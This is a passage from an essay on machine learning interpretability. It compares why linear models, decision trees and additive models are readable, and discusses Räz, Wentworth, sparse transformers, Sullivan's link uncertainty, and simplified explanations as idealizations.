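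The usual procedure for trees drops one feature at a time. It relies on an extra condition never weakening a guarantee, but an extra condition can lower a probability. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have debts and no job, and all combinations are equally common. An applicant with debts and a job is approved. Her chance of approval is three in four if we know nothing about her, but falls to one in two if we know only that she has debts.

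Combining readable models can also reverse which type is easier to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) found that explanations are easier to compute for a combination of a few trees than for a combination of a few linear models. This is plausible because a vote among linear classifiers is no longer linear and resembles a small neural network. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies which properties of trees, rule sets and rule lists make them hard to explain, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends complexity analysis to additive models.

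### Why linear models and trees are readable for different reasons

The swap between linear models and trees fits an account from philosophy. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, examines what people grasp when they understand the function a trained model computes, leaving aside how the model was trained and whether it is right about the world. On his account, people grasp a function if they can tell how its output changes with the input, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating.

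People understand a linear model through its formula. Linear functions are the only ones in which each feature contributes separately and the same change in a feature always has the same effect. Someone who learns that an extra square metre adds 12 to the predicted rent of one flat therefore knows that it adds 12 for every flat.

People understand a tree through how it divides the cases. A reader who knows what the tree predicts for people under 25 with a juvenile record can't infer what it predicts for anyone else, so they have to start with the whole division and work down to the predictions. Räz looked for a mathematical property that both kinds of model share and found none, since even small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous. The only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that predicts the average rent for every flat.

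These are the same properties that made Barceló's queries easy. A computer can rank the features of a linear model because their contributions are separate and constant, and it can count a tree's approvals because the tree has already divided up the cases. Räz's definitions were quite different from those of Barceló and colleagues, so their agreement is some evidence that the difference between the models is real.

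Generalized additive models (GAMs) keep only part of what makes linear models readable. A person can still consider the effect of floor area on rent without knowing a flat's distance from the centre, but has to look at a plot, because an extra square metre may add more to the rent of a small flat than a large one. Räz also discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a function from lines with a single bend and multiply some of them together to represent interactions. The final size of a MARS model is chosen by penalising both the number of terms, as in a sparse linear model, and the number of bends, which correspond to splits in a tree. Räz notes that no theory determines how to weigh the two penalties against each other.

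Räz concludes that interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, the model gets larger, the effects of single features become more irregular, and interactions become more complex. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. But these four factors don't combine into a single score. A small decision tree may involve an interaction among five features, which nobody could plot, and still be readable because each step is a yes-or-no question. Räz compares this to mathematics, where theorems need different methods of proof but people can still tell whether a given proof works.

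He doesn't discuss GPs, but his account suggests why people struggle to read an ordinary GP, which has neither a linear model's separate terms nor a tree's division of the cases.

Räz accepts Lipton's point that a linear model's weights may change with the choice of features, but sets it aside as a problem about understanding the world. That position is consistent, but many people want the weights in order to understand the world.

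### What the labels contribute

Everything Räz and Barceló et al. say about readable models would still hold if the features were numbered instead of named. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that much of the explanation comes from the names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the diagram, the season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler makes the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

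The words in the diagram are not part of the mathematics, though they make the model look very easy to interpret. Wentworth points out that the same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his productivity the next day. Replacing the words with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged but make it look much less interpretable.

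He thinks interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A programmer can name a node "tree", but checking that the node reliably tracks trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. He even suggests that neural networks' lack of labels is an advantage, because nobody is tempted to think they understand the networks.

The rent formula shows how far this goes. Without names it reads

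output = 200 + 12a − 30b

Without labels, a person can still calculate every output, and a computer can still answer the same kinds of query, but nobody can tell whether −30 is reasonable. In the pneumonia project, the doctors could discuss the rule about asthma only because it contained the word "asthma". People therefore need labels to notice most of a model's mistakes.

Wentworth's argument is weaker for inputs than for internal parts. Someone measured the floor area of each flat, so the label on that input has a basis outside the model. The label may still be wrong, as it was when staff recorded normal heart rates as zero in the pneumonia data, but people can check it against the records. An internal quantity produced by training has no such outside basis for its label. For example, the "bone spur" score also carried information about cartilage thickness, so its label described only part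 of what it contained.

A reply to the post accepts its main point but calls the title too strong. If a task takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters with deep learning and five with a probabilistic model, deep learning is obviously less interpretable. If the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, calling deep learning less interpretable may still be literally true, but it is misleading because people can understand neither model. The reply proposes a more modest title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

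A further comment describes two cases in which the smaller number is available. People may already understand a process well enough to restrict the model heavily, as in many physics experiments, or the data may be so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to find. The COMPAS data plausibly belong to the second case. For a bank choosing between a scorecard and a network, the reply is a better guide than Wentworth's title. His argument matters more for anyone who hopes that building a system as capable as a language model from logic or probability would make it readable.

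### Choosing the parts in advance

If people have to match labels to a network's internal parts, it might help to train networks whose parts are easier to match. In an online debate among researchers in 2025, sceptics objected that this requires guessing in advance how the world divides into parts, which they compared to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. They argued that small changes won't fix a wrong guess, and that researchers learn from a failed design only that their guess was wrong, not which guess would have been better. Their example was the random forest, which consists entirely of decision trees but is still hard to understand when it is large.

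A researcher who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers replied that a rough guess can be useful. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once, and the features they find seem closer to real concepts than single neurons are. Requiring sparse connections as well made the circuits much smaller. Neither method should have worked if progress required a nearly perfect guess.

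Evidence on individual weights also supports a middle position. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds many readable weights in sparse models, but points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A label that fits a weight in one task may therefore mislead in another. In a linear model, by contrast, a weight has the same role in every prediction.

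Another participant described training a language model on bacterial DNA so that its neurons would be readable. The participant had hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known 22-letter sequence patterns, but instead found groups of neurons, each active at one position within the patterns. People could interpret these neurons afterwards but hadn't predicted them. This is stronger evidence against choosing labels in advance, as concept bottlenecks do, than against sparsity, which doesn't require labels to be chosen beforehand.

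### Whether complexity prevents understanding

A scientist may care less about a model's parts than about what people can learn from it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that how much people can understand with a neural network is limited mainly by a lack of scientific evidence connecting it to the phenomenon it models, rather than by its complexity. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. According to Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sullivan compares such networks to scientists' toy models. Until there is more evidence for the link, they show only how something could happen.

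Two cases support Sullivan's view. The logistic regression from the pneumonia project was simple but wrong for its purpose. Its asthma weight was easy to read, and a clearer formula would not have helped, because the project lacked evidence about patients who didn't receive the extra care. A clearer formula would not help a doctor who reads a suppressor variable as a medical finding, either.

Räz mentions protein structure prediction as a spectacular scientific success of deep learning. The AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can simulate the network, but biologists can determine the shapes of some proteins in the laboratory and compare them with its predictions. Where the two agree, biologists have good reason to rely on similar predictions, and they can learn a protein's shape without examining the network's weights.

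Biologists learn less about why the protein has that shape. Räz and Claus Beisbart have disputed Sullivan's view, and in this case the answer depends on what understanding means. If it means knowing reliable facts about a phenomenon, evidence for the link may be enough. If it means being able to explain the phenomenon, a biologist would also want to know which regularities the network has found, and the network's opacity is then an obstacle.

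In later work, Sullivan says that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works. This narrows the disagreement, but much of interpretability research is an attempt to find those features in large networks. In a small additive model, people can read them directly. Transparency also helps researchers assess the link between a model and what it represents, as when they saw the asthma term and knew which connection between the model and patients to doubt.

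### Simplified explanations as idealizations

Rudin objects to explanations of black boxes because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict truth. Scientists regularly use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions, such as ignoring air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall from a roof. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also defends simplified explanations on these grounds.

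A student can safely leave air resistance out when calculating how a stone falls, because air makes almost no difference and the student knows it has been left out. The same calculation would be useless for a feather. Similarly, an explanation of a network can be literally false and still good, as long as what it leaves out doesn't matter for the question at hand and people know that it leaves something out.

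By this standard, the description of the bracket-counting circuit in the sparse language model was a successful idealization. It left out more than a thousand connections but correctly predicted that long lists would cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues could also make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so a reader could choose how much to simplify.

A small decision tree that agrees with a lender's network on 90% of applicants may give an auditor a fair idea of the lender's policy. But it would give an applicant among the other 10% a false account of her own case, and she probably couldn't tell. Rudin's objection holds here because the distortion affects exactly what she wants to know.

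Truth is not enough either, since the lender's explanation that added a young applicant's age was true but misleading. So an idealization can be less misleading than an accurate statement, if its readers know its limits.

The defence does not justify a doctor's use of the pneumonia model, because the model leaves out the extra care that the doctor has to decide whether to give.

An idealization could work for the protein network. Suppose someone summarised the network by saying that it tends to place the water-repelling parts of a protein on the inside, away from the surrounding water. This summary would leave out nearly everything the network computes, but a biologist could still test it by replacing a water-repelling part with a water-attracting one in the input and checking whether the predicted shape changes as expected. If it did for many proteins, the summary would be a useful idealization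 of the network. Laboratory measurements of the altered proteins would then show whether the summary was also true of the proteins themselves.
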